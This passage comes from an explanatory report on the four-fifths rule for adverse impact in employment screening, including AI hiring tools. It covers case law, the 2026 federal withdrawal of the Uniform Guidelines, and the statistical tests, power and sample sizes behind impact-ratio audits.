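The four-fifths rule applies to whatever cutoff an employer has chosen. A separate passage in the Guidelines, which the U.S. Department of Labor adopted jointly with the other agencies, covers how to choose one. Cutoffs should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". An employer that ranks applicants on a validated test may set a higher cutoff if applicants who score below it have little or no chance of being hired, but it should consider the degree of adverse impact.

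Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not justify using it to rank applicants. A recruiter who reads down an AI tool's list until her interview schedule is full is ranking applicants, even if the vendor calls the tool a screen. Employers who validate a test should also look for other ways of using it that have less adverse impact, such as setting a lower cutoff.

The best-known case on cutoffs is *Lanning v. SEPTA*. SEPTA, the transit authority for the Philadelphia area, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of men and 12% of women passed, an impact ratio of about 0.20. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully, so SEPTA could not justify the time limit just by showing that faster runners made better officers.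 The court upheld the limit in 2002, after SEPTA presented evidence that people who passed the run had success rates of 70% to 90% on job standards, compared with 5% to 20% for people who failed.

Few screening scores could meet that standard as clearly. In the Taylor-Russell calculation, performance rises in a straight line with the score, with no sudden drop at any point. In the earlier example with a validity of 0.5, scoring a tenth of a standard deviation below average lowers an applicant's chance of succeeding only from 50% to 48%. An employer can defend a minimum score only by defining acceptable performance and then deciding how much risk of failure to accept.

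Having a limited number of places does not automatically justify a cutoff. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), an appeals court rejected the cutoff on a New York City police exam, which was based on how many officers the city needed. The court would have let the city hire candidates from the highest score down if the city had shown that the exam was good enough to justify ranking them.

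Memphis planned a pass mark of 70 on a written test for promotion to police lieutenant, then lowered it to 66 so that the impact ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), an appeals court still upheld a finding of disparate impact, based on other statistics. The score of 66 had no connection to the ability to do the job.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ended within-group scoring, also forbids different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can still lower a single cutoff for everybody, but the legal risk depends partly on when it does so. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise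 be liable for disparate impact. The Court did not object to employers considering, before a test, how to make it fair to everyone. An employer that wants to compare impact ratios at several cutoffs is therefore legally safer using past data than waiting for this year's results.

### From enforcement guide to fairness metric

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned the rule into a general definition of unfairness. A 2015 paper on fair classification introduced a "disparate impact" metric based on the rule, and several of the rule's details were lost in the process.

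| Guidelines | Metric |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence | A low ratio is disparate impact |
| Applies to hiring, promotion and similar decisions | Applies to any favourable or unfavourable decision |
| Compares each race, sex and ethnic group | Compares any two groups |
| The group with the highest rate is the benchmark | The majority group is the benchmark |

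The last change can hide a disparity. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, 6.7% of group A and 9.5% of group B pass at a cutoff of 70. If group A is the majority, the metric is 9.5/6.7, or about 1.4, which isn't flagged because it is above 0.8. The Guidelines' ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.70, which is evidence of adverse impact against group A. Some software solves this by also flagging ratios above 1.25. Watkins and colleagues propose the same correction but misprint the upper limit as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, instead of 1/0.8.

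The metric spread through free software toolkits that check models for bias. The vendor pymetrics, described earlier, called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" in the documentation for its toolkit Audit-AI. Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the same limits to other measures, such as false positive rates, and gave a model a "pass" if it stayed within them. By February 2022 people had downloaded four such toolkits more than 600,000 times. More than half of those downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which neither calls the metric disparate impact nor suggests a limit, so the total overstates the problem. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a limit in Fairlearn, seen none and copied the 80% from IBM's toolkit.

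Courts have never treated 0.80 as the legal test. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and several appeals courts have since declined to treat it as decisive. As Raghavan and Kim explain, judges usually ask whether chance could account for the difference in selection rates, and some also ask whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice. A ratio below 0.80 does not always support a claim, and an employer with a higher ratio can still face one. Even a proven disparity only obliges the employer to justify its procedure.

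### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether the right people passed because, as Raghavan and Kim point out, it depends only on each applicant's group and the model's decision. An employer that has already used a screener cannot check this, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A developer can do more, since its training data normally include outcomes such as sales figures or how long people stayed. Raghavan and Kim want developers to report how well the model predicts those outcomes, overall and for each group, and whether people with the same score perform equally well regardless of group.

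Software that optimises for the ratio can satisfy the rule without treating applicants any more fairly. Developers can instruct an algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.80. Many vendors do something similar by hand, removing data that contribute to the gap and rebuilding the model until it satisfies the rule. In the example with 200 applicants, 8 more members of group B would have to pass the screen to reach 0.80. The ratio would be the same whether those 8 were the most able people the model had wrongly rejected or people with little chance of passing the interview.

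A vendor can also improve its audit result through its choice of test data. If it added 20 strong group B applicants to the same 200 and all of them passed, group B's selection rate would rise from 30% to 44% and the ratio from 0.60 to 0.88, with no change to the model. If the audit tests for statistical significance, a small dataset also helps the vendor, because it seldom gives a significant result. Even an honest vendor must guess who will apply, and a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta. For these reasons, Raghavan and Kim argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from later claims.

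### The case for the rule

The agencies defended the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers on the Guidelines. They preferred a practical measure of whether a difference was substantial because, in small samples, even a large real difference often fails a significance test. They also denied that the rule tolerates discrimination of up to 20%, since it only helps them decide whether there is adverse impact to investigate.

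The argument for using the four-fifths ratio is more persuasive now that software screens enormous pools. If an employer passes 60% of one group and 59% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each, the difference is highly statistically significant, yet the ratio is 0.98. Investigators who relied on significance tests alone would pursue employers with many applicants, whereas the ratio measures the size of the gap. Anyone with the pass rates can also calculate it.

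Despite their criticisms, Raghavan and Kim see advantages in comparing selection rates. If a company's past managers unfairly rated one group's work as poor, a model that reproduces those ratings will look accurate, and checks that rely on the ratings will miss the bias. The impact ratio does not use the ratings, so it can still reveal the gap in selection rates. Comparing selection rates also pushes developers to look for models with smaller disparities, and several models can be about equally accurate while differing considerably in their disparities.

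These are good reasons to use the ratio to decide where to look first, but weaker reasons for a fixed limit of 0.80, which tolerates a much larger score gap at a lenient employer than at a selective one. An agency with few investigators would therefore spend more of their time on selective employers than the score gaps warrant.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the rule to software that screens applicants, but cautioned that the rule is not always appropriate and cannot replace a significance test. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025, soon after the change of administration.

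### The Justice Department's opinion

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, was constitutional. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the department's Office of Legal Counsel, answered on 9 June that it was not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

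Gaiser starts from the principle that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to press others to do so. An employer liable for unequal results has a reason to manage them by race, as New Haven did. He concludes that disparate-impact law is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and he reads three limits into Title VII to confine the law to that purpose.

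An employer would need only a rational business reason for a practice, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. SEPTA could then have defended its running test without proving that 12 minutes was the minimum standard.

Applicants would also have to show that the particular practice caused the disparity, which is difficult if they cannot tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected them.

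Finally, the plaintiffs would have to identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparate impact. A lower cutoff would seldom qualify because, if the scores have any validity, it reduces the share of hires who succeed.

Gaiser considers the Guidelines' validation rules unlawful because they demand far more of employers than the law does. He counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. His opinion does not discuss the 80% line, but he regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer would break the law by lowering a cutoff for everybody to bring the ratio of selection rates between racial groups up to 0.80.

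The weakest part of the argument is its account of the statute. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court ruled against the employer although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Gaiser replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, since Duke Power introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the result, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives. When Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, it said it was codifying the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989, but Gaiser takes much of his more lenient standard from later cases about housing and voting.

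He also objects that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the Guidelines bring race into nearly all hiring. This overlooks that the four-fifths rule is meant to set aside most small differences. His stronger point is that an employer has to count applicants by race before it can know whether it meets the rule. It is up to the courts, which the opinion does not bind, to decide whether that counting amounts to pressure to discriminate.

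### The federal withdrawal

On 31 July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, acted on the opinion by removing references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. It kept the requirements that selection practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The rule took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two steps, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). As of July, the agency planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding the interpretive parts, including the validation framework, effective January 2027. Withdrawing the duty to keep records by race, sex and ethnic group requires a separate proposal and public comment. By October, the agency had sent its planned rescission to the White House for review, Law360 reported. As of early December, there were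 no news reports of a final rule.

The EEOC's decision would not change other agencies' copies of the Guidelines. The U.S. Department of Labor's version was still in the federal code in mid-June, although President Trump had revoked the executive order on federal contractors that was part of its legal basis.

The EEOC has also given up related tools. In October it voted to rescind guidance about screening out people with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). On 8 December the commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Without those reports, the agency will find it harder to spot employers with unusually few members of a group in a job.

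### What remains in force

The disparate-impact provisions of Title VII remain law, and only Congress or the courts can change that. A rejected applicant can still sue, and must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does, the applicant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Gaiser's opinion does not address the age discrimination statute.

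The rescission of the Guidelines may also hurt employers. The National Law Review notes that it removes their standard method of proving business necessity while leaving them open to lawsuits. The publication advises employers to keep their records because judges may still consult the validation principles, which reflect decades of research and Supreme Court precedent.

Some state and local rules are becoming stricter. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools, and New York City requires bias audits of such tools. California explicitly applied its employment discrimination rules to automated decision systems in October 2025. Its regulations also adopt the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines* by name, so the four-fifths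 rule could survive in California, where it began, after its federal repeal.

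## How chance distorts the verdict

Suppose 300 people, 60 of them from a minority group, apply for 30 places, and the employer takes the 30 highest scorers. De Corte and Lievens (2005), in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*, calculated the exact probability of every possible outcome. If both groups' scores follow the same distribution, minority applicants get six places on average. In 24% of such pools, however, they get four or fewer, so the impact ratio is 0.62 or lower and the employer falls below 0.80 even though its test has no score gap.

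Chance affects automated screening through who happens to apply, even though software usually gives the same person the same score every time. De Corte and Lievens treat each group's applicants as a random draw from a much larger population, and a different 300 applicants would have produced a different top 30.

The table gives the chance that the minority group wins a given number of places or fewer, for three sizes of score gap.

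| Minority hires | Impact ratio | No gap | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.7% | 14.6% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 11.0% | 32.1% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 24.2% | 53.2% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 42.0% | 72.5% | 96.0% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 60.9% | 86.2% | 98.8% |

With a *d* of 0.5, as in the running example, the four-fifths rule flags adverse impact in 88.5% of pools. It misses the gap in the rest, where the minority group gets five or more places by chance.

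A single hire can change the verdict. The ratio is exactly 0.80 with five minority hires and 0.62 with four. The drop is large because the number of places is fixed, so each place the minority group loses goes to the majority.

These figures count only results that go against the minority group, but the rule can also flag a disparity against the majority. That happens here when minority applicants get eight or more places. The chance of this is 23% if the test has no score gap. Altogether, one group or the other falls below 0.80 in about 47% of pools with no score gap.

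Sackett and colleagues reprint the table in their 2009 chapter and observe that large deviations are most likely when few minority applicants compete for few places. Larger pools reduce these deviations more slowly than one might expect. De Corte and Lievens also consider 5,000 applicants, 1,000 of them from the minority, competing for 750 places on a test with a *d* of 0.4. The impact ratio falls between 0.43 and 0.61 in about nine rounds out of ten.

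In small pools, chance also raises the average ratio of the minority group's selection rate to the majority's. When 18 majority and 2 minority applicants compete for 3 places and the test has no gap between the groups, the ratio averages 1.49 rather than 1. The ratio can never fall below zero but can rise far above 1, so a few high ratios pull the average up. At a *d* of 0.5, the ratio averages 0.64 in pools of this size, compared with 0.42 in an infinitely large pool. An auditor who averages the ratios of many small hiring rounds will therefore understate the gap.

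### False alarms and missed gaps

Two papers in *Management Science* measured two kinds of error in 1979, the year after the agencies issued the Guidelines. A *false alarm* is a flag raised by chance when the groups' true selection rates are equal. A *missed gap* occurs when the true rates differ but the observed ratio stays above the limit.

In *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Greenberg (1979) calculated the rule's rates of false negatives and false positives for two and three groups over a range of true pass rates. He concluded that the rule would miss many cases of discrimination and often flag employers who treated every group alike.

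By the standard formulas, if two groups of 50 applicants each have a true pass rate of 50%, one group's observed rate falls below 80% of the other's about a quarter of the time. With 200 applicants in each group and a true pass rate of 10%, this happens about 45% of the time, even though the groups are four times as large. If the true rates are 50% and 35% and each group has 50 applicants, the 80% rule misses the gap more than a quarter of the time.

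False alarms become more common as groups are added. The rule compares the lowest rate with the highest, and chance tends to push those two rates further apart when there are more groups. Greenberg calculated how many applicants each group would need to offset this, for up to ten groups.

Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) instead assumed that the employer selects a predetermined number of people, and gave a simple model for the exact probability of each error. De Corte and Lievens's calculation is also of this type.

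According to Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, the committee that first proposed the rule feared that many of the people enforcing it would not understand statistical tests. The EEOC then adopted the rule without simulating it. Roth and colleagues simulated it for hiring in two stages, where applicants must pass the first to reach the second.

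In their first study, both groups came from identical populations, the pools had 200, 400 or 2,000 applicants, and the minority share varied. With 200 applicants, 12% of them minority, and selection ratios of 0.30 or 0.10, the rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time. A simpler case with a single hurdle shows why. If an employer hires 20 of these 200 applicants, two minority hires put the minority hiring rate at 0.81 of the majority rate, which passes the four-fifths rule, while one puts it at 0.39, which fails. Chance alone leaves the minority group with one hire or none 27% of the time.

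The second study used realistic score gaps between ethnic groups. Employers who gave a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the rule about 75% of the time. That figure reflects both real gaps and chance, and an employer who sees only one ratio below 0.80 cannot tell them apart. Roth and colleagues found that false alarms were a particular problem with 200 to 400 applicants and fewer than 50 hires. Following up each violation with a significance test made false alarms much rarer.

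Another safeguard is the "N of 1" rule. An analyst checks whether the violation would disappear if the employer had hired one more minority applicant and one fewer majority applicant. In the 300-applicant example, it disappears with four minority hires but not with three. The rule lowers the false alarm rate against the minority group from 24% to 11%, and the chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5 from 88.5% to 73%.

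### Testing for chance

The two-proportion z-test is the usual way to check whether chance could explain a difference in pass rates. In this report's first example, 60 of 120 applicants in group A passed (50%), as did 24 of 80 in group B (30%).

The analyst starts by assuming that both groups have the same true pass rate, and estimates it from everyone together: 84 of 200, or 42%. The next step is to calculate how far apart the two observed rates typically land by chance, using

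standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)],

where *p* is the combined rate and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants. Here it is 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points. The actual difference of 20 points is 2.81 times as large. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 5 times in 1,000. This probability is the *p-value*, and analysts conventionally call a result significant when it is below 5%, which corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard errors. Courts would describe the result as 2.81 "standard deviations", a unit that has nothing to do with the standard deviation of applicants' scores.

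The z-test relies on the normal curve, which approximates poorly when only a few people pass. *Fisher's exact test* avoids the approximation by counting possible outcomes. It treats as fixed that the employer hired 30 of 300 people and that 60 of the 300 belonged to the minority group. If group membership made no difference, every possible set of 30 hires would be equally likely. Of those sets, 3.7% have two or fewer minority hires, the same figure as in the "No gap" column above.

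De Corte and Lievens use this one-sided test, which counts only results against the minority group. With it, two or fewer minority hires indicate adverse impact. Federal judges have preferred a two-sided test, which also counts equally unusual results in the other direction. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, report that the appeals court in *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987) recommended a two-sided test at the 5% level.

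Statisticians disagree about how to compute the two-sided p-value. The statistical software company StatsDirect adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one, which gives 5.6% for two minority hires. Many authors double the one-sided p-value, which gives 7.4%. Both are above 5%, so the two-sided test shows adverse impact only if the employer hires one minority applicant or none. At a *d* of 0.5, that happens in 23.7% of pools, which is half the one-sided test's chance of detecting the gap.

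Fisher's test is stricter than its nominal 5% because the number of hires is always a whole number. In this example, the cutoff for significance falls between one minority hire and two, and no cutoff gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. The actual rate is 2.7%, counting disparities in both directions. The *mid-p correction* compensates by counting only half the probability of the observed result. For two minority hires, it lowers the p-value from 5.6% to 4.2%, which makes the result significant.

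| Minority hires | Impact ratio | z-test | Fisher's exact test | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 34% | 47% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 15% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The last three columns are two-sided p-values. An impact ratio of 0.44 is not significant under any of the tests, although it looks very bad. At two hires, the verdict depends on the test, so an analyst who tries all three can reach either conclusion from the same 30 hires by choosing which one to report.

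In *Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small*, Collins and Morris (2008) used simulations to compare significance tests for group disparities. All the tests often missed real gaps. The z-test worked reasonably well except in extremely small samples, and Collins and Morris advised against Fisher's test because it was too conservative. In *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, Biddle and Morris (2011) found that the mid-p version outperformed Fisher's test across a wide range of typical conditions. It also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, although in some conditions it was slightly less likely to detect a real gap. An auditor with a small pool should therefore commit to mid-p before seeing the results.

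### A range for the ratio

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap might be. A *confidence interval* does, by giving a range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The impact ratio is lopsided, since it can't go below 0 but has no upper limit, so analysts calculate the range for its logarithm, which is closer to a normal curve. De Corte and Lievens give the standard deviation of that logarithm as

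√[(1 − *p*B)/(*n*B·*p*B) + (1 − *p*A)/(*n*A·*p*A)],

where *p*A and *p*B are the selection rates. The denominators are simply the numbers of people who passed in each group, so the uncertainty comes mostly from the group with fewer passes.

For the 200 applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.60. Its logarithm is −0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Taking 1.96 standard deviations on either side and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.88. The interval excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But it includes 0.80, so the true ratio might satisfy the four-fifths rule even though the observed ratio is 0.20 too low.

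For four minority hires among 300 applicants, the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.22 to 1.70, so the result is compatible with either a severe disadvantage or a large advantage for the minority group. If nobody from one group passes, the logarithm of the ratio is undefined, and the analyst has to add a small amount, usually half a person, to the counts first.

### What a result is worth as evidence

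*Power* is the probability that a test flags a gap that really exists. In the 300-applicant example at a *d* of 0.5, power is 88.5% for the four-fifths rule, 49.5% for mid-p and 23.7% for the two-sided Fisher's test. When no gap exists, they falsely flag one against the minority group 24.2%, 3.7% and 0.8% of the time, respectively.

A violation of the four-fifths rule is about 3.7 times as likely with a *d* of 0.5 as with no gap, which is modest evidence of a gap. A significant Fisher's test is about 30 times as likely, which is strong evidence. When the result is not flagged, however, the rule is more informative than Fisher's test. A ratio of 0.80 or more is 6.6 times as likely without a gap as with one, while a non-significant Fisher's test is only 1.3 times as likely, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from it.

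Employers often present a non-significant result as proof that their screen is fair. Cascio and Aguinis call this a misuse of the test, because failing to detect a difference may only mean there were too few applicants. They also stress that a significant result doesn't establish the cause of a disparity. The court in *Palmer v. Shultz* explained that a disparity can come from unlawful discrimination, a legitimate cause or chance. A test can make chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

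A test sometimes has no power to detect a disparity. De Corte and Lievens consider a pool of 500 applicants, 50 of them from the minority, with 25 places. If the employer hires no minority applicant, the impact ratio is zero. Yet chance would produce this result in 6.7% of pools, so it is not significant at the 5% level even on the one-sided Fisher's test. When 20% of applicants belong to the minority and the employer selects 10% of the pool, the one-sided test's power to detect a *d* of 0.5 rises from 15% with 200 applicants to 50% with 300, 73% with 500 and 95% with 1,000.

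### How many applicants an audit needs

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of applicants needed in each is

*n* = [1.96·√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84·√(*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B))]² / (*p*A − *p*B)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 from the required power, because 80% of a normal curve lies below 0.84. The table applies the formula to a true impact ratio of 0.80.

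| Group A's selection rate | Group B's selection rate | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 74 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 2% | 1.6% | about 17,300 |

Detecting the same ratio takes more than 200 times as many applicants at a selection rate of 2% as at 90%. At low rates, detection depends mainly on the number of people who pass. At both 10% and 2%, the test needs between 320 and 350 successful applicants from group A, however many people apply. An employer who hires 40 people a year for a job may change the software before collecting enough data on that job.

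This kind of comparison needs more applicants in total when the groups are unequal in size. For example, 60 minority and 240 majority applicants, 300 in all, provide about as much information as two groups of 96, or 192 in all.

The GPT-3.5 audit of teaching applicants described earlier included about 312 White and 80 Hispanic applicants. With groups of that size and a pass rate of about 23% at the strictest cutoff, a z-test would have detected a true impact ratio of 0.80 only about 13% of the time. The apparent reversal between cutoffs in that study is therefore weak evidence about whether the gap changes direction.

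### What a cutoff throws away

An auditor who has the scores can detect the same gap with fewer applicants by comparing the groups' average scores. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spreads and the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations, this takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3², or about 175 applicants per group. Comparing pass rates takes more, and how many more depends on the cutoff.

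| What the auditor compares | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | – | 175 |
| Pass rates, 90% of group A passing | 0.93 | 450 |
| Pass rates, 50% of group A passing | 0.76 | 280 |
| Pass rates, 10% of group A passing | 0.57 | 610 |
| Pass rates, 2% of group A passing | 0.46 | 1,980 |

A cutoff reduces every score to a yes or a no, while an average reflects how far apart the scores are. At a cutoff of 55, a score of 56 counts the same as a 90, and a 54 counts the same as a 10.

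For small gaps, one can work out how much information survives. Shifting a normal curve by a small *d* changes the share above the cutoff by about *d* times φ(*z*), the height of the curve at the cutoff. The chance variation in that share depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that passes. Compared with using the scores themselves, the pass rates keep

φ(*z*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

of the information. This is 64% when half the applicants pass, 34% when a tenth pass and 12% when 2% pass. At a strict cutoff, nearly everyone fails, and the audit learns almost nothing from comparing one failure with another.

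The sample sizes rise more slowly here than in the previous table because a fixed *d* produces a lower, more easily detected impact ratio at strict cutoffs. At a selection rate of 2%, a fixed impact ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.09, which is hard to detect by any method.

Comparing average scores can miss a disparity, because groups with equal averages but unequal spreads can still pass at different rates. A sensible auditor would compare both the averages and the pass rates at the employer's cutoff, with confidence intervals to show how uncertain the pass rates are.

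### When the pool is very large

In huge pools, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, because the z-test's standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants. If about half of each group passes, the smallest significant gap is 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 applicants per group, 0.44 points with 100,000 and 0.14 points with a million. A 0.14-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.997. A vendor that pools applications from all its clients will easily have this many applicants.

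The federal government and an association of Black firefighters challenged New York City's written exams for its fire department. On one exam, with a cutoff of 70, 13,495 of 13,877 white candidates passed (97.2%), as did 1,190 of 1,393 Black candidates (85.4%). The impact ratio was 0.88, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the gap in pass rates was 21.8 standard deviations. The city argued that the large number of candidates had produced the statistically significant result, and asked the court to apply only the four-fifths rule.

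The federal judge, Garaufis (2009), rejected this in *Memorandum & Order*, writing that the city "has it backwards" because large samples make a test more reliable. In an example the city had accepted, six heads in ten coin flips are weak evidence that a coin is unfair, but 600 heads in 1,000 flips show that it almost certainly is. The government's expert had repeated his calculations with the samples cut by 90%, and the differences in pass rates were still significant. The judge also relied on the expert's estimates that the exam had eliminated 165 Black candidates who would have passed at the white rate, and that 30 more Black firefighters would have been appointed without the disparity.

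The judge was right that a large sample does not create a false gap, and the city's gap was not trivial. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the two pass rates imply a *d* of about 0.86, larger than the 0.79 given earlier for ability tests. Black candidates failed more than five times as often as white candidates, and the impact ratio was high only because nearly everyone passed.

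The city's own hiring shows what happened at a stricter cutoff. The city ranked passing candidates by their scores on the written exam and a physical test, plus extra points for things such as city residency, and hired from the top without reaching the bottom of the list. The government's expert counted the candidates the city never reached as having effectively failed, which gave pass rates of 70.3% for white candidates and 41.5% for Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. These rates imply a *d* of about 0.75, close to the earlier estimate, even though the impact ratio had fallen by a third.

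Three years later, the same judge faced the opposite combination. On a new exam, the projected success rate of Native American candidates was below 80% of the white rate in two of the four years that the city planned to use it. According to the lawyers Califano and Kappelman (2012), he saw no adverse impact because the difference was less than two standard deviations, and he approved the city's use of the exam to rank candidates. There were few Native American candidates, so the difference may have fallen below that threshold mainly because there was too little data to detect a disparity.

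### Requiring both size and significance

An obvious remedy is to act only on gaps that are both statistically significant and large enough to matter, a quality usually called *practical significance*. Scott Morris, who worked on both the small-sample studies above, said that scientific thinking and legal practice were "out of sync" on this subject, according to SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychology. He has co-edited a book meant to bring them together.

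*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact (2012)* proposes requiring a minimum effect size for a finding of adverse impact. It suggests measuring effect size with *d* or the percentage of variation in outcomes explained by group membership. The paper argues that this would spare employers and courts trivial claims and let agencies concentrate on practices that discriminate.

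Requiring a gap to be both statistically significant and below the four-fifths threshold cannot increase power, because the gap has to pass two checks. In small pools, the significance test is the harder one. In the 300-applicant example, every significant result against the minority group also has an impact ratio below 0.80, so adding the four-fifths rule doesn't change the result. Even so, a two-sided Fisher's test detects a *d* of 0.5 in only 23.7% of pools. A double requirement therefore gives employers with few applicants a great deal of protection, whether or not their screens create a disparity.

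In large pools, requiring both statistical significance and a ratio below 0.80 amounts to applying the four-fifths rule alone, because almost any ratio below 0.80 is significant. An observed ratio of 0.80 becomes significant at about 190 applicants per group when half of group A passes, and at about 1,570 per group when a tenth passes.

Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 42.5%, a ratio of 0.85, and each group has 1,000 applicants. A z-test alone detects the gap 92% of the time, but requiring a four-fifths violation as well cuts the detection rate to 11%. With more applicants, the combined rate falls towards zero because the observed ratio gets closer to 0.85. If the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the combined check flags it about half the time at most, no matter how much data the auditor collects.

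That may be what a regulator wants, if a ratio of 0.85 is unimportant. But the verdict then depends on how the regulator measures the size of a disparity, and several measures change with the cutoff. A combined check that used the four-fifths rule would not have flagged the New York exam with the 21.8 standard deviations. The disparity would also have looked small by the percentage of variance explained, since race accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who passed. A minimum *d* of 0.5 would have flagged the exam both at the pass mark of 70 and at the line where the city stopped hiring.

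## Several hurdles and pooled jobs

The checks so far cover one screen for one job. Most employers put applicants through several screens in a row, and a vendor's records cover many jobs. Suppose an employer uses an automated screen, a phone interview and a final interview, and group B passes each of them 90% as often as group A. Each stage, or *hurdle*, satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with an impact ratio of 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73.

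| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this hurdle | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | – |
| Pass the automated screen | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass the phone interview | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pass the final interview | 1,000 | 729 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

An applicant has to pass every hurdle, so a group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each hurdle. The ratio of two groups' overall rates is therefore the product of their ratios at each hurdle. If every hurdle has the same ratio, that ratio must be at least 0.894 for the overall ratio to reach 0.80 with two hurdles, 0.928 with three and 0.956 with five.

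*Fair Pipelines* (2017) applies the same multiplication to a two-stage hiring model, but counts only applicants who would do the job well. In the earlier example with a validity of 0.5 and a cutoff of 55, able members of group B passed 73% as often as those in group A. If a second hurdle had the same effect on the able people who reached it, able members of group B would pass both about half as often as those in group A.

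### Who reaches the next hurdle

The multiplication is exact only if each ratio is calculated from the people who reached that hurdle, and they are not a random sample of the applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate a case with a pool that is 80% White and 20% Black and two hurdles that each pass half of the people who reach them. One hurdle combines an ability test with a biographical questionnaire, and the other combines a structured interview with a measure of conscientiousness. Their inputs imply a score gap of 0.78 on the ability pair and 0.23 on the interview pair, and a correlation of 0.31 between the two pairs.

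The last column below gives their results. The ratios for the separate hurdles are calculated from their inputs and rounded.

| | First hurdle | Second hurdle | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview pair first | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Ability pair first | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

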